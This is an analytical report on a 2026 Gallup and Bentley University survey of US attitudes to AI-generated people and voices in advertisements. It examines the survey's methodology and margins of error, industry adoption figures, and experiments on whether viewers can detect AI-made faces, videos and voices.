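# The 2026 Gallup survey on AI-generated people in advertisements

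## Advertisements made with AI and the people in them

In a May 2026 survey of 3,270 US adults by Gallup and Bentley University, 75% found it acceptable for a business to use artificial intelligence (AI) to brainstorm or draft an advertisement, provided the business disclosed it. But 62% found it unacceptable for a business to create the people or voices in an ad with AI, even with disclosure. In the same survey, 79% said they had seen an ad in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. The results appear in Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026).

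AI here means generative AI, software that produces new text, pictures, video or sound from a written instruction (a prompt) or an example. An AI-generated person is a human figure in an ad whose image or performance came from such software. Brainstorming happens near the start of work on an ad, and the people are usually added much later, after other stages of work.

### From the brief to the finished video

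An ad usually starts with a brief, a short document in which the advertiser sets out what it wants to sell, to whom and on what budget. Writers and art directors at an agency work up a few ideas from it. They draft scripts or headlines for the better ones and sketch the scenes as a storyboard, so the client can reject an idea before anyone hires a camera crew. The next stage, which is expensive, involves casting, a studio or location, a day or more of filming and a session with a voice actor. Editors then cut the footage, correct the colour and add music. Finally, somebody has to adapt the film to different formats, because a campaign might need a 30-second television spot, a six-second version, a vertical clip for phones and many still banners.

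Generative AI can do some of the work at each of these stages. In drafting use, AI helps employees brainstorm or produce early versions, and none of its output has to reach the public. For example, a copywriter can ask a chatbot for fifty slogans and keep one, and an art director can generate storyboard frames instead of drawing them. Final content is the text, images or video that the audience sees. AI can produce that too, from a two-line product description to a complete film with a presenter who talks to the camera.

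*AI and Ad Creative* (2026), by the research firm Advertiser Perceptions, gives the most detailed breakdown of how advertisers use AI. Its online survey in January 2026 questioned 303 people who help decide where US advertising money goes, all with at least $1 million to spend over the following year. Of these, 190 worked for companies or clients that already used AI in their "creative", the trade's word for the text, pictures and film in an ad. The most common use among the 190 was enhancing material, for instance by refining a photo, at 74%. Copywriting, still images and video ads followed at 72% each, and 63% used AI to refit an ad to each platform's specifications. Half used it for strategy and ideas, and 40% for voiceovers. Only 38% had AI generate an entire asset.

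Much of the appeal of generative AI in video advertising is that it can make different versions of an ad. EMARKETER's *Nearly 40% of video ads will use genAI by 2026, says IAB* (2025) reports that the top reason for using it is to tailor ads to specific audiences (42%), ahead of changing the visual style (38%).

"An ad made with AI" can mean many things. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the US trade body for digital advertising, gives several examples in its January guidance on when advertisers should tell the audience about AI (IAB, 2026). In one hypothetical case, a supplement company places real photographs of its bottles in AI-made kitchens and gyms. In another, a furniture retailer uses AI to generate both the furniture and the room instead of photographing them. The guidance also includes a real ad for the financial exchange Kalshi that was generated from a text prompt. Debra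 Aho Williamson, whose firm Sonata Insights studies AI advertising with IAB, said in Beet.TV's *Gen AI Ads* (2026) that the AI part might be the whole concept, a digital character, or only a background. A viewer who tells a pollster that an ad looked AI-made could have any of these in mind, and some of them contain no person.

### The kinds of artificial person

In the simplest case, the model in an advertisement does not exist. In the August 2025 issue of *Vogue*, the clothing brand Guess ran a two-page ad showing a slender AI-generated woman in two outfits from its summer collection. The photography magazine Aperture noted that the model's face changed subtly from one image to the next, and that small print at the top of the page credited the work to "Seraphinne Vallora on AI". Seraphinne Vallora is a marketing studio founded by two architecture graduates, one of whom describes its origins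 in Dezeen's *Architects "are the ones who discovered the power" of AI imaging*. New York law uses the term "synthetic performer" for a computer-made performer whom nobody could recognise as a particular real performer.

A digital replica is a computer-made likeness or voice of a particular real person, living or dead. The Swedish fashion chain H&M makes replicas with the person's consent and calls them "digital twins". It planned twins of 30 models, working with their agencies, according to AiNews's *H&M to Feature AI-Generated Model Twins in Upcoming Ad Campaign*. FashionUnited's *H&M turns to AI 'digital twins' in new campaign* dates the first images to 2 July 2025. According to BBC's *H&M to use digital clones of models in ads and social media*, H&M told the trade press that the models would keep the rights over their replicas and that it would pay them much as it pays for ordinary pictures,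 at rates agreed with their agents. The models may also license their replicas to other brands, according to PYMNTS's *Digital Doppelgangers*.

Francheska Pujols, a New York model, says she did not consent to having her image altered with AI. PetaPixel's *Model Sues Fashion Brand After it AI-Generated Pictures of Her* (2026) reports that on 22 May 2026 she sued Rainbow Shops, a budget clothing retailer that had photographed her in its clothes. Her complaint alleges that Rainbow used AI to produce and publish altered images of her in suggestive poses after her contract had expired, according to OECD's *Model Sues Fashion Brand Over Unauthorized AI-Generated Images* (2026). Rainbow denies any wrongdoing. The status of the case is unclear. DIYPhotography's *The First AI Model Lawsuits Are Here, and Photographers Should Pay Attention* reports that the suit was withdrawn while the two sides seek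 a private resolution, but Day Pitney's *AI Replicas Put Fashion Brands at Risk* (2026) still described what appears to be the same case as pending on 27 August. Neither account mentions a court finding, so the claim that Rainbow replicated her without consent remains an allegation.

AI voices can likewise be cloned from a particular person or invented. The basketball player LeBron James sued the sports app company PlayVision on 17 November 2026 over an AI ad that, he alleges, used his name, likeness and a simulation of his voice without permission. The video drew about a million views on X within a day, according to EconoTimes' *LeBron James Sues PlayVision Over AI Ad Allegedly Using His Likeness* (2026). In another of IAB's examples, a generic AI narrator with an invented voice explains a software product's features in a demonstration video.

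Virtual influencers are invented characters with their own social media accounts, who post regularly and promote products to their followers. IAB's example of an AI-generated persona is Lil Miquela, a slightly awkward choice because the character's makers launched it in 2016 with conventional computer graphics, years before today's generators existed. Newer influencers can be made directly with an image generator.

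IAB replaced its January guidance on 18 August 2026. Judging by Rijo (2026), *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*, the new version classifies artificial people in much the same way. Both versions also treat AI-generated people who fill out a crowd or background as a separate category.

Gallup reports a single figure, 62%, for "people or voices", which doesn't distinguish H&M's paid models from the pictures Pujols complains of. Someone might object to the pictures but not to the paid models.

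### How the software makes a person, and what it saves

Many image generators are diffusion models, which developers train on a vast collection of captioned photographs. They add varying amounts of random noise to the photographs and train the model to predict the noise from each noisy picture and its caption. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it, guided by the advertiser's prompt, until a picture remains. If the prompt is "a woman in a striped dress on a café terrace", the woman's face will usually not be that of any particular person.

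The software also produces a different face each time, because each picture begins from fresh static. This is a plausible reason why the Guess model's features varied between images. The usual way to keep one recognisable character across a campaign is to give the software reference pictures of the face along with the prompt, or to train it further on a set of them. Replicas of real people work on the same principle. According to AiNews, H&M's replicas were made from photographs of each model from various angles and under various lighting.

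Video generators commonly apply the method to many frames at once to keep faces, clothes and movements consistent between frames. The advertiser can start from text alone or supply a still image for the software to animate.

Voice generators learn from recordings paired with transcripts. They can read a script in a stock voice, as an anonymous narrator, or approximate a particular person's voice from a sample of their speech. The same software can therefore produce a harmless voiceover or an unauthorised clone, depending on whose recording was used and whether that person agreed. For a talking presenter, another program matches the lips to the sound, though some video generators now produce picture and speech together.

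Saving money is an obvious reason to make advertisements with AI. IAB and Sonata Insights surveyed 104 US advertising executives between October 2025 and January 2026, and 64% named cost efficiency as a benefit of AI. PPC Land (2026) reports that cost efficiency rose from fifth place in 2024 to become the top answer, while creative innovation slipped from 64% to 61%. These figures reflect executives' opinions rather than audited budgets. Advertisers rarely publish what the same ad would have cost with and without AI, so there is no reliable figure for the saving per ad.

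Using an invented model saves the model's fee as well as the cost of the studio, crew and travel. Using a replica on H&M's terms saves much less, mostly by avoiding the shoot, because the model is still paid. PYMNTS mentions faster campaign turnaround in H&M's case but doesn't give a number of days. Some advertisers are not yet convinced that the results are worthwhile. IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), a press release of 14 July, reports that 96% of smaller buyers of video advertising are dissatisfied with their current level of generative AI use, and that more than four in ten want more proof of performance.

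### How common the practice is

Most large advertisers now use AI somewhere in their creative work, but estimates of the share vary. Agile Brand Guide's *IAB and Sonata* (2026) gives a figure of 83%, from an IAB survey of 104 executives. In the same month, Advertiser Perceptions found that 63% used it and another 28% planned to start. Both surveyed people at companies with at least $1 million to spend, and the 20-point gap is too wide for small samples alone to explain. The wording probably accounts for some of it. IAB's figure covers AI in the creative process, which would include brainstorming, whereas Advertiser Perceptions asked about generating creative assets for campaigns.

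European figures are higher still, but they use looser definitions, since a firm can use AI, even for marketing, without showing the public an AI-made picture. *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing* (Rijo, October 2026) reported that 86% figure among only 50 advertising businesses. In Britain, IPA's *The hard stats on where the industry stands with AI* puts AI use at 95% of businesses in the advertising sector, compared with 16% of UK businesses overall.

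The share of ads made with AI is a better measure of what audiences see than the share of firms using it, and the newest figures are for video. Nearly two in three US buyers of digital video advertising use generative AI for their video creative, up from half in 2025, according to IAB's July release. IAB expects generative AI to be used in one-third of their ad assets this year and 43% by 2027.

That last number warrants some caution because IAB's earlier forecast was too high. In July 2025, IAB put the share of digital video ads built or enhanced with generative AI at 30% and expected it to reach 39% in 2026 (Marketing Dive, 2025). A year later, the 2026 figure was one-third, and IAB now gives the 2025 figure as one-fourth. The total could also include ads that were only enhanced with AI, such as one with real actors and an AI-cleaned soundtrack.

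Advertisements with AI-generated people make up only part of these totals, and the industry surveys barely count them. Advertiser Perceptions asked about six types of asset, from copywriting to animation. None of them was a human figure, and the closest was voiceovers. If 63% of advertisers use AI and 40% of those use it for voiceovers, then about a quarter of all advertisers in that survey do so. The same calculation gives about 24% who use AI to generate entire assets, whether or not those assets include people.

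The only count that singles out AI-generated people comes from viewers. About half of Britons say they have seen AI-generated actors in ads, according to the polling company YouGov. Because this figure relies on what people noticed, it leaves out AI-generated actors they took for real and includes real actors they took for AI-generated.

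## How the survey was run and what it found

Gallup, a US polling company, has run the Business in Society survey every year since 2022 with Bentley University, a business-focused university in Massachusetts. Most of the 2026 questionnaire was not about advertising. Gallup's *Bentley University* page lists topics including prices, profits, workplace diversity, jobs and whether companies should take public stances.

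The advertising questions appear to be new. Gallup (2025), the report on the previous round, covered trust in businesses' use of AI, the effect of AI on jobs, and concern about uses such as hiring and self-driving cars, but gave no results on ads. Without an earlier figure to compare with the 62%, the survey can't show whether the objection is growing or fading.

### Who answered

The 3,270 adults answered online between 4 and 11 May 2026, according to the methodology note in eMarketer's *Young Consumers Are Most Likely to Say Businesses Using AI to Generate* (2026). They belonged to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of roughly 100,000 people who have agreed to take surveys. The panel is probability-based, which means that Gallup recruits members by contacting randomly chosen landline numbers, mobile numbers and home addresses, and nobody can volunteer. For a particular survey, Gallup usually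 draws a second sample from within the panel, allowing for some groups replying less often than others (Gallup, 2022). Members receive about $5 per survey on average.

Many online polls instead use opt-in samples of people who signed up on their own, often to earn money, so the pollster doesn't know any given adult's chance of being included. The standard formulas for sampling error depend on that chance, which Gallup points out is known when people are recruited at random.

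Panel members also seem to take more care over their answers. Raynes's *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels* describes a web survey that Gallup gave to 2,220 of them in autumn 2025. Gallup checked the responses for 20 signs of carelessness or automation, such as rushing or choosing the same option repeatedly. Among panel members, 57% passed every check, compared with 38% of 7,069 people from opt-in samples who had taken a nearly identical survey. Gallup also tried seven simpler screening rules, which on average flagged about 2% of its panel members as possible problems. Gallup was testing its own panel, and the survey was short and used well-established questions. Even so, bots and careless respondents seem unlikely to account for much of the 62%.

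Non-response is a bigger worry. According to Gallup's 2022 figures, roughly 10% of the people it tries to recruit join the panel, and about 40% of invited members complete a typical 15-minute survey that stays open for a week. If that 40% rate held in May 2026, Gallup sent about 8,200 invitations. Together, the two rates imply that about four of every 100 people Gallup tries to recruit would join and then complete a given survey. The true number is lower because some members leave. Members under 30, those with no more than a high school education, and Black and Hispanic members leave at higher rates than others.

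The survey also missed people who don't go online, because it ran on the web. Gallup can reach about 80,000 of its members by email and can survey the rest by post or phone. The effect on the national figures is probably small. If a tenth of adults were out of reach, and 80% of them would reject AI-generated people and voices, compared with 62% of everyone else, the national figure would be 64%.

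Gallup corrects for uneven participation by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. If adults under 30 made up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, each of their answers would count double. Gallup weighted the May answers by age, education, gender, race, Hispanic ethnicity and region, using targets from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. It usually does this by raking, which means adjusting the weights to match one characteristic at a time and repeating the process until they match every target at once.

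Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the pollster measures and includes in the weights. eMarketer's list includes neither political party nor attitude to technology. If people who join a survey panel and answer online are keener on AI than other people of the same age, education and region, the weighted results will still be too favourable to AI. The results could equally be too unfavourable, and the published figures aren't enough to tell.

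### How precise the percentages are

The margin of error at 95% confidence is ±2.4 percentage points for results near 50% and ±1.4 points for results near 10% or 90%. If Gallup drew many samples in the same way, and random sampling were the only source of error, about 95% of the ranges given by these margins would contain the true figure.

A sample of 3,270 might seem to deserve a smaller margin. In a simple random sample, every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. The margin at 50% would then be

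1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,270) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 points. The published margin is 1.4 times as wide. Variance grows with the square of the margin, so the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling method increase the variance, is about 1.4², or 2. Dividing 3,270 by the unrounded design effect gives an effective sample of about 1,670, or roughly 1,700. The survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of that many people. The margin for results near 10% leads to almost the same answer, with a design effect of about 1.9.

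Unequal weights probably account for most of the loss. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Two respondents with weights of 1 and 3, for example, count as (1 + 3)² / (1² + 3²) = 1.6 equally weighted respondents.

A design effect of 2 is no reason to distrust the survey. The 2025 round had 3,007 respondents and a margin of error of ±2.8 percentage points, which implies a higher design effect of about 2.5 and an effective sample of 1,225. Between the two rounds, the number of respondents grew by 9% and the effective sample by more than a third.

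### The questions and the national results

Applying the effective sample to each percentage gives a separate margin for each of the national results that Gallup reports.

| Subject of the question | Result | Approximate margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ads in the past 30 days that looked AI-made | 79% had seen them | ±2.0 |
| Businesses' use of AI to create ads | 49% negative | ±2.4 |
| | 32% neutral | ±2.2 |
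| | 19% positive | ±1.9 |
| AI for brainstorming and early drafts | 75% acceptable | ±2.1 |
| AI for the final text, images or videos | 53% acceptable | ±2.4 |
| AI for people or voices | 62% unacceptable | ±2.3 |

The 79% records an impression, since nobody checked how businesses had made the ads that respondents remembered.

Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the exact wording of the question about feelings: "How do you feel about businesses using artificial intelligence to create ads?" Respondents could choose "very positive", "somewhat positive", "neither", "somewhat negative" or "very negative". The 49% combines the "somewhat negative" and "very negative" answers. The 32% whom Gallup calls neutral chose "neither". Some of them may have mixed feelings about AI in ads, and others may never have thought about it.

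Gallup found that 49% viewed the practice negatively, just short of a majority. The web description of its release nevertheless says "most Americans" view it negatively, and Gallup repeats that line on its page of Bentley research. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 51%, so a bare majority is possible. "Most" would be correct for people who expressed a positive or negative view, 72% of whom were negative (49 out of 68). The body of the release is more careful and describes views as "generally more negative than positive", which the figures clearly support.

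In the other three questions, Gallup asked whether particular uses were acceptable. In the text of its release, Gallup paraphrases these questions instead of quoting them, although small differences in wording could matter. Only the paraphrases of the questions about using AI for drafting and about AI-generated people or voices mention clear disclosure by the business.

While 53% of adults find AI-made final content acceptable, only 19% feel positive about businesses creating ads with AI. At least 34% therefore accept such content without feeling positive about the practice, and they may only be tolerating it.

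At least 24% of adults accept the use of AI for drafting but have a negative view of AI advertising in general, since the 75% who accept the first and the 49% who view the second negatively add up to 124%. They may have taken "create ads" to mean that AI produces the whole advertisement, whereas in the drafting question, employees stayed in charge.

Some adults who don't dislike AI advertising in general also object to AI-generated people and voices. Overall, 62% rejected them but only 49% had a negative view of AI advertising, so at least 13% of adults rejected them despite having a neutral or positive view.

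### Where acceptance falls

*Americans Accept AI in Ads Until It Replaces Real People* (Webber, 2026), published on the website of the local newspaper The Citizen on 2 December, is a typical summary of these results. Gallup similarly concludes that consumers appear willing to accept AI as a creative tool but less comfortable when it replaces people's images and voices.

Webber's one-line summary of the findings leaves out the 53% who accept AI in final content. Acceptance falls by 22 points between drafting (75%) and final content (53%). For AI-generated people and voices, 62% call them unacceptable, so at most 38% can accept them, a further drop of about 15 points. The larger drop is therefore between using AI in drafts and using it in what the audience sees.

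The second drop could be somewhat larger than 15 points, since the remaining 38% may include people who skipped the question. But it would exceed the first drop only if acceptance of AI-generated people and voices were below 31%, which would mean more than 7% of adults gave no answer. The figures for adults under 30 don't have this problem, because eMarketer's *Gen Z's AI ad skepticism puts brand authenticity under the microscope* (2026) gives the share who rejected each use. In that group, rejection rises by 29 points at the first step and 13 at the second.

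A simple model makes the national pattern easier to see. Suppose that everyone answered all three questions, that anyone who accepts AI-generated people and voices also accepts AI-made final content, and that anyone who accepts final content also accepts drafting use. The results would then divide adults into four groups:

- 38% accept all three uses.
- 15% accept drafting use and final content, but reject people and voices.
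- 22% accept drafting use only.
- 25% accept none of them.

Webber's headline best fits the 15%, who are the smallest group. If "accept AI in ads" is read more loosely to mean accepting any use at all, the headline also fits the 22%, for a total of 37%. But the 22% had already rejected AI-made final content in general, so it would be odd to describe them as accepting AI until it replaces people. Under the same model, the margin of error on the 7-point difference between the two drops is about ±3 points, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference.

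Contrary to the model, some people will have accepted a later use while rejecting an earlier one, but part of the result doesn't depend on the model. The 53% who accept AI-made final content and the 62% who reject AI-generated people or voices add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must hold both views. If sampling error had inflated both percentages by their full margins, the minimum would still be about 10%.

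The overlap could be as high as 53% only if everyone who accepts AI-made final content rejects AI-generated people and voices. All the support for AI-generated people and voices would also have to come from adults who reject AI-made final content. Few people seem likely to hold that combination of views, so the true overlap is probably not far above the minimum.

The headline is partly right, since a substantial minority of adults accept finished ads made with AI but object to AI-generated people or voices in them. The main drop in acceptance is elsewhere, though. An advertiser who read only the headline might conclude that the public is relaxed about AI-made copy and product shots, when as many as 47% of adults don't accept AI-made final content.

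"Replaces real people" is also an interpretation. Gallup uses similar language in its commentary, but its paraphrase of the question refers only to creating people or voices. A business might generate a crowd behind a real athlete, or add a narrator to a low-budget product demonstration that would otherwise have had only captions. Neither use necessarily takes work from a performer. Even so, respondents may well have been thinking about lost work when they answered.

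### Limits of the questions

The drafting question and the question about people and voices both assumed clear disclosure, so the survey can't show how disclosure affects the answers. Without a label, the share who object might still be 62%, or it might be 80%. Gallup could have tested this by asking a random half of the respondents the same questions without mentioning disclosure, but it reports no such comparison. Respondents also didn't react to a label on a real ad, as they would in a labelling experiment.

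It is less clear whether the final-content question also specified disclosure. Gallup doesn't repeat that condition when it reports the 53%, but it says that this majority "also" finds the use acceptable, which suggests that the condition carried over from the drafting question. If it didn't, the 22-point drop combines the effects of two changes, moving AI into the finished ad and removing the promise of disclosure. Some people who accepted disclosed drafting use might then have accepted final content too if it were disclosed. This is the most serious uncertainty in comparing the two drops, and the exact wording of the question would settle it.

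The uses also overlap. "Final text, images or videos" covers a written product description, a picture of a sofa and a film full of AI-generated actors. Some respondents may have pictured the sofa and called final content acceptable, while others may have objected because they pictured the actors. The first drop in acceptance may therefore already include some of the objection to AI-generated people. Asking about final content with no people or voices would have separated that objection more cleanly from objections to AI-generated final content in general.

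One survey question covered both AI-generated people and AI-generated voices, so someone who dislikes AI-generated faces but doesn't mind an AI voiceover had to give one answer for both. A company that films real actors and adds an AI narrator can't tell from the 62% how many people would object to its ad. The shares who object to AI voices and to AI faces could each be much lower than 62%, provided that enough people object to at least one of them.

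Gallup's release doesn't explain why respondents answered as they did. Noah Giansiracusa, a Bentley professor of mathematics and data science, suggests on the university's page that people want communication from companies to be "authentic and human-to-human". That may be right, but Gallup doesn't report asking respondents whether they agree.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults in the same survey think AI does more harm than good. Even if all of them reject AI-generated people and voices, at least another 23% of adults reject them without holding that view. The view therefore can't explain the whole objection.

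It is harder to tell whether worry about jobs is linked to these objections. In the same release, 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Since 62% reject AI-generated people or voices, at least 41% must hold both opinions. That minimum isn't evidence of a link, because about 49% (79% of 62%) would hold both if the opinions were unrelated. To look for a link, Gallup would have to compare how often people who expect job losses object with how often everyone else does.

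## Whether viewers can tell that an advertisement was made with AI

In the survey, 79% of US adults believed they had seen at least one AI-made ad in the previous 30 days. The figure doesn't measure how many such ads each person saw or how many ads businesses make with AI. Gallup's release first describes ads that "clearly appeared" to come from AI, but a paragraph later says only that they "looked like" they did, so the 79% may include people who only had a hunch.

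Viewers can mistake a human-made ad for an AI-made one (a false alarm) or an AI-made ad for a human-made one (a miss).

### How the two mistakes affect the 79%

False alarms add up quickly, because every ad is another chance to make one. As an illustration, suppose someone sees 100 ads in a month, none of them made with AI, and has a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting each one. If the judgements are independent, the chance of suspecting at least one ad is

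1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. If everybody saw 100 such ads, a false-alarm rate of about 1.55% would produce Gallup's 79% without a single AI-made ad in existence. Many people probably see far more than 100 ads a month. With 1,000 ads, a rate of only 0.1% gives the same 63%.

The calculation assumes that everyone is equally suspicious. If half of viewers suspect 2% of ads and the other half never suspect any, the average rate is still 1%, but only 43% of people would report an AI-made ad.

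Failing to spot AI-made ads lowers the figure. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 ads are AI-made, and are good enough that the viewer has only a 2% chance of spotting each one, with no false alarms. The chance of noticing at least one is then 45%. More than half of such viewers would tell Gallup they had seen no AI-made ads, even though they had seen 30, and most of the rest would have noticed only one.

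Viewers mistake AI ads for human-made ones and vice versa, and the survey can't separate the two errors. The 79% figure is probably too low as a measure of exposure. IAB expects generative AI to play a part in a third of video buyers' ad assets this year, so almost anyone who regularly sees ads must have seen one made with AI. But some of the people who said yes will have been thinking of an ad that humans made, even if they had also seen AI ads.

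### A test with real advertisements

Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026) describes one of the few recognition tests that used ads. The market research company and Syracuse University tested 20 ads for ten brands on 3,000 US consumers. Ten were existing human-made ads, and the other ten were AI-made counterparts. To make each counterpart, a Syracuse professor had Google's Gemini infer the original's brief and write a shot list for a new ad, then gave the list to OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2. Respondents watched in a setting designed to be as distracting as ordinary viewing. Of those who saw an AI-made ad, 25% were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Of all viewers, 40% were uncertain either way.

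Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) gives a different number for what seems to be the same question. Only 13% of people who saw an AI-made ad were at least somewhat confident that it was made with AI. The same share suspected AI in the human-made ads, all of which dated from before 2021.

Neither account explains the discrepancy. If the rates were 13% and 13%, viewers' suspicions were no guide to which ads were AI-made, and if they were 25% and 13%, the suspicions were a weak guide. Either way, at least three-quarters of the people who saw an AI-made ad failed to identify it with any confidence.

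The 13% false-alarm rate is also far above the 1% in the illustration. At that rate, someone would need to see only 11 human-made ads to have a 78% chance of suspecting that AI made at least one of them. The rate in daily life is surely lower, because Ipsos asked viewers directly whether AI had made the ad, and few people ask themselves that about every commercial.

Early versions of the AI-made ads contained strange movements, disfigured bodies and people eating awkwardly, and the team regenerated the flawed ones until the results seemed good enough to test. An advertiser with less time might publish ads that are easier to recognize as AI-made.

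### Faces, video and voices

Most research on whether people can recognize AI-made media uses portraits, short clips and recorded sentences rather than advertisements. Participants usually see or hear equal numbers of real and AI-made items and label each one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The largest recent experiment on video is reported in *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, 973 US adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. They distinguished AI clips from real ones with 62.5% accuracy.

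Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar 60% among 87 viewers of 36 clips, but the result varied widely with how the clip was made. Viewers recognised 79% of clips that began as a still image and only 43% of those generated from text alone. Different programs produced the two types, so the gap may reflect the programs more than the method. The researchers' averages imply that viewers answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time, which doesn't support the general bias they describe towards assuming that clips were synthetic.

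Many ads combine real footage with AI alterations, which may be harder to detect. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists labelled 22 clips and identified fewer than half of the AI-manipulated ones.

The evidence on faces is less consistent. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) found about 65% accuracy among 54 people. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary viewers did worse than chance. Two groups, of 61 and 62 people, identified 31% and 30% of the synthetic faces, and they tended to suspect real faces more often than synthetic ones. When other participants saw one face of each kind side by side and had to pick the synthetic one, they were right 42% of the time. Because every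 pair contained one synthetic face, this second result can't be explained by a general habit of answering "real" and instead shows that the synthetic faces looked more real.

Differences in the pictures could explain much of the disagreement. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, a system that trains one network to generate faces and another to tell them from photographs. Sulimani and colleagues took their artificial faces from a commercial website, cropped them to an oval and removed the colour. Their participants had also seen every face twice before classifying it and had rated the artificial faces as clearly more attractive, which may have helped them identify those faces.

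Other image studies have mixed results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants judged portraits with 54% accuracy and needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than guessing. Few people look at an ad for that long. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes an earlier study in which 50,444 people correctly classified 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of authentic ones. Those pictures included full figures and group scenes, which give a generator more chances to make a visible mistake than a head shot does.

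Whether listeners can detect an AI voice depends a lot on whether it copies a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested 300 listeners on clones of 220 speakers and found accuracy of about 64%. Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, neither of which is typical of a commercial. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran experiments with 50 listeners each, comparing clones with invented voices of the kind that advertisers use for voiceovers. Listeners could usually tell the invented voices from human ones, but they couldn't reliably tell the clones from human voices.

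The table splits the results by type of item, which shows both kinds of mistake. Chance is 50% in every cell.

| Experiment | Material | Participants | AI items recognised | Human items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Video | 973 | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video | 87 | 57% | 64% |
| *Reality Perception Gap* | Altered video | 225 | 44.5% | 66.9% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Faces | 54 | 64.9% | 64.7% |
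| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Cloned voices | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Invented voices | 50 | 59% | 81% |

In every row but the last, people mistook roughly a third or more of the genuine items for AI. They knew that some items were artificial and had to choose, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for someone half-watching television. But they do show that people readily suspect genuine material once the question is raised. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), one group watched an unaltered video, and some of them still said it was digitally altered.

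The two experiments by Lavan and colleagues also suggest that false alarms depend on which other voices people hear. Both used the same 40 human recordings. Listeners accepted 81% of them as human when the other voices were invented, but only 62% when the other voices were clones. If advertising works the same way, better AI-generated people will cause more misses and make viewers more doubtful about real actors.

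### Cues and confidence

Sulimani and colleagues asked participants how they had decided. Two-thirds (67%) mentioned skin texture and other surface details, such as a lack of blemishes. Many (44%) relied on a gut feeling or emotional reaction, which might include the unease some people feel at almost-human figures. Particular features, such as the eyes or eyebrows, came up in 37% of answers, and symmetry or spacing in 35%.

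Gray and colleagues gave people about five minutes of training in spotting errors such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or a strange join between hair and face. A new group of 70 ordinary viewers then caught 51% of synthetic faces, compared with 31% among untrained viewers, but this only brought their overall accuracy to about chance. Among "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, the rate was 64% with training and 41% without. The method also depends on the generator leaving errors, and an advertiser who checks the pictures will throw out the worst ones.

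Feeling sure is a poor sign of being right. Sulimani and colleagues found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy. (Their paper prints the correlation as −0.46, but the accompanying p-value of 0.74 fits −0.046, so the decimal point has probably slipped.)

In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, participants' average certainty (64%) was close to their average accuracy (62.5%), but certainty differed little between the least and most accurate participants. The least accurate quarter got 45% right and were 62% certain, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and were 67% certain. Some of that contrast is due to luck. With 18 clips each, people of identical ability would still have scores with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the 14 that the researchers observed. The bottom quarter therefore includes many people who were unlucky. Even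 allowing for this, certainty varied much less than accuracy, and participants on average placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high in the ranking.

Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, based on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, reports that most Americans don't have much confidence in their ability to detect AI-made content. That is compatible with the 79%, because noticing one blatant fake in a month takes little skill, and people can do so while knowing that they miss others.

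### Voters who say AI ads fooled them

A poll by Scripps News and Talker Research, published on 14 October 2026, asked about political ads in the election campaign, so it doesn't measure how often commercial ads deceive people. *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reported the results. A little over an hour later, the figure in the headline had changed to 43%, although the web address still contained the 40. The change is presumably a correction, so 43% is the better figure to quote.

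To say that an ad fooled them, and not just that they saw one that looked AI-made, voters must have believed the ad at first and later decided that it was AI-made. The 43% therefore leaves out everyone who is still fooled. It could also include voters who wrongly decided that a genuine ad was AI-made. The figure could overstate or understate how many people AI political ads deceived, but it does show that a large minority of voters think they have been fooled.

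### The examples behind the 62%

When Gallup asked about AI-generated people and voices, respondents had to imagine examples. The easiest to recall are those they had noticed, which are probably worse than average because convincing ones pass as human. Someone who remembers a presenter with melting fingers may be rejecting that presenter, having seen a better one without realizing it was AI-generated.

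This could apply to most of the people who object. Since 79% of adults had recently seen an ad that looked AI-made and 62% reject AI-generated people or voices, at least 41% belong to both groups, which is about two-thirds of those who object. But Gallup doesn't report what they had in mind, and some objections have nothing to do with quality. Someone who thinks businesses should hire actors would presumably reject even a flawless AI-generated person.

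The 62% figure is therefore a poor predictor of how viewers will react to an AI-generated person they believe is real. It may be a better predictor for labeled ads, because Gallup's question assumed clear disclosure and a viewer who reads the label doesn't have to recognize the AI-generated person unaided.

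## How the answers differ by age, party, country and question

Gallup found that 66% of adults under 30 view businesses' use of AI to create ads negatively, compared with 49% of all adults. Democrats and Republicans also differ by 23 points.

| Group | Negative view of businesses using AI to create ads |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% |
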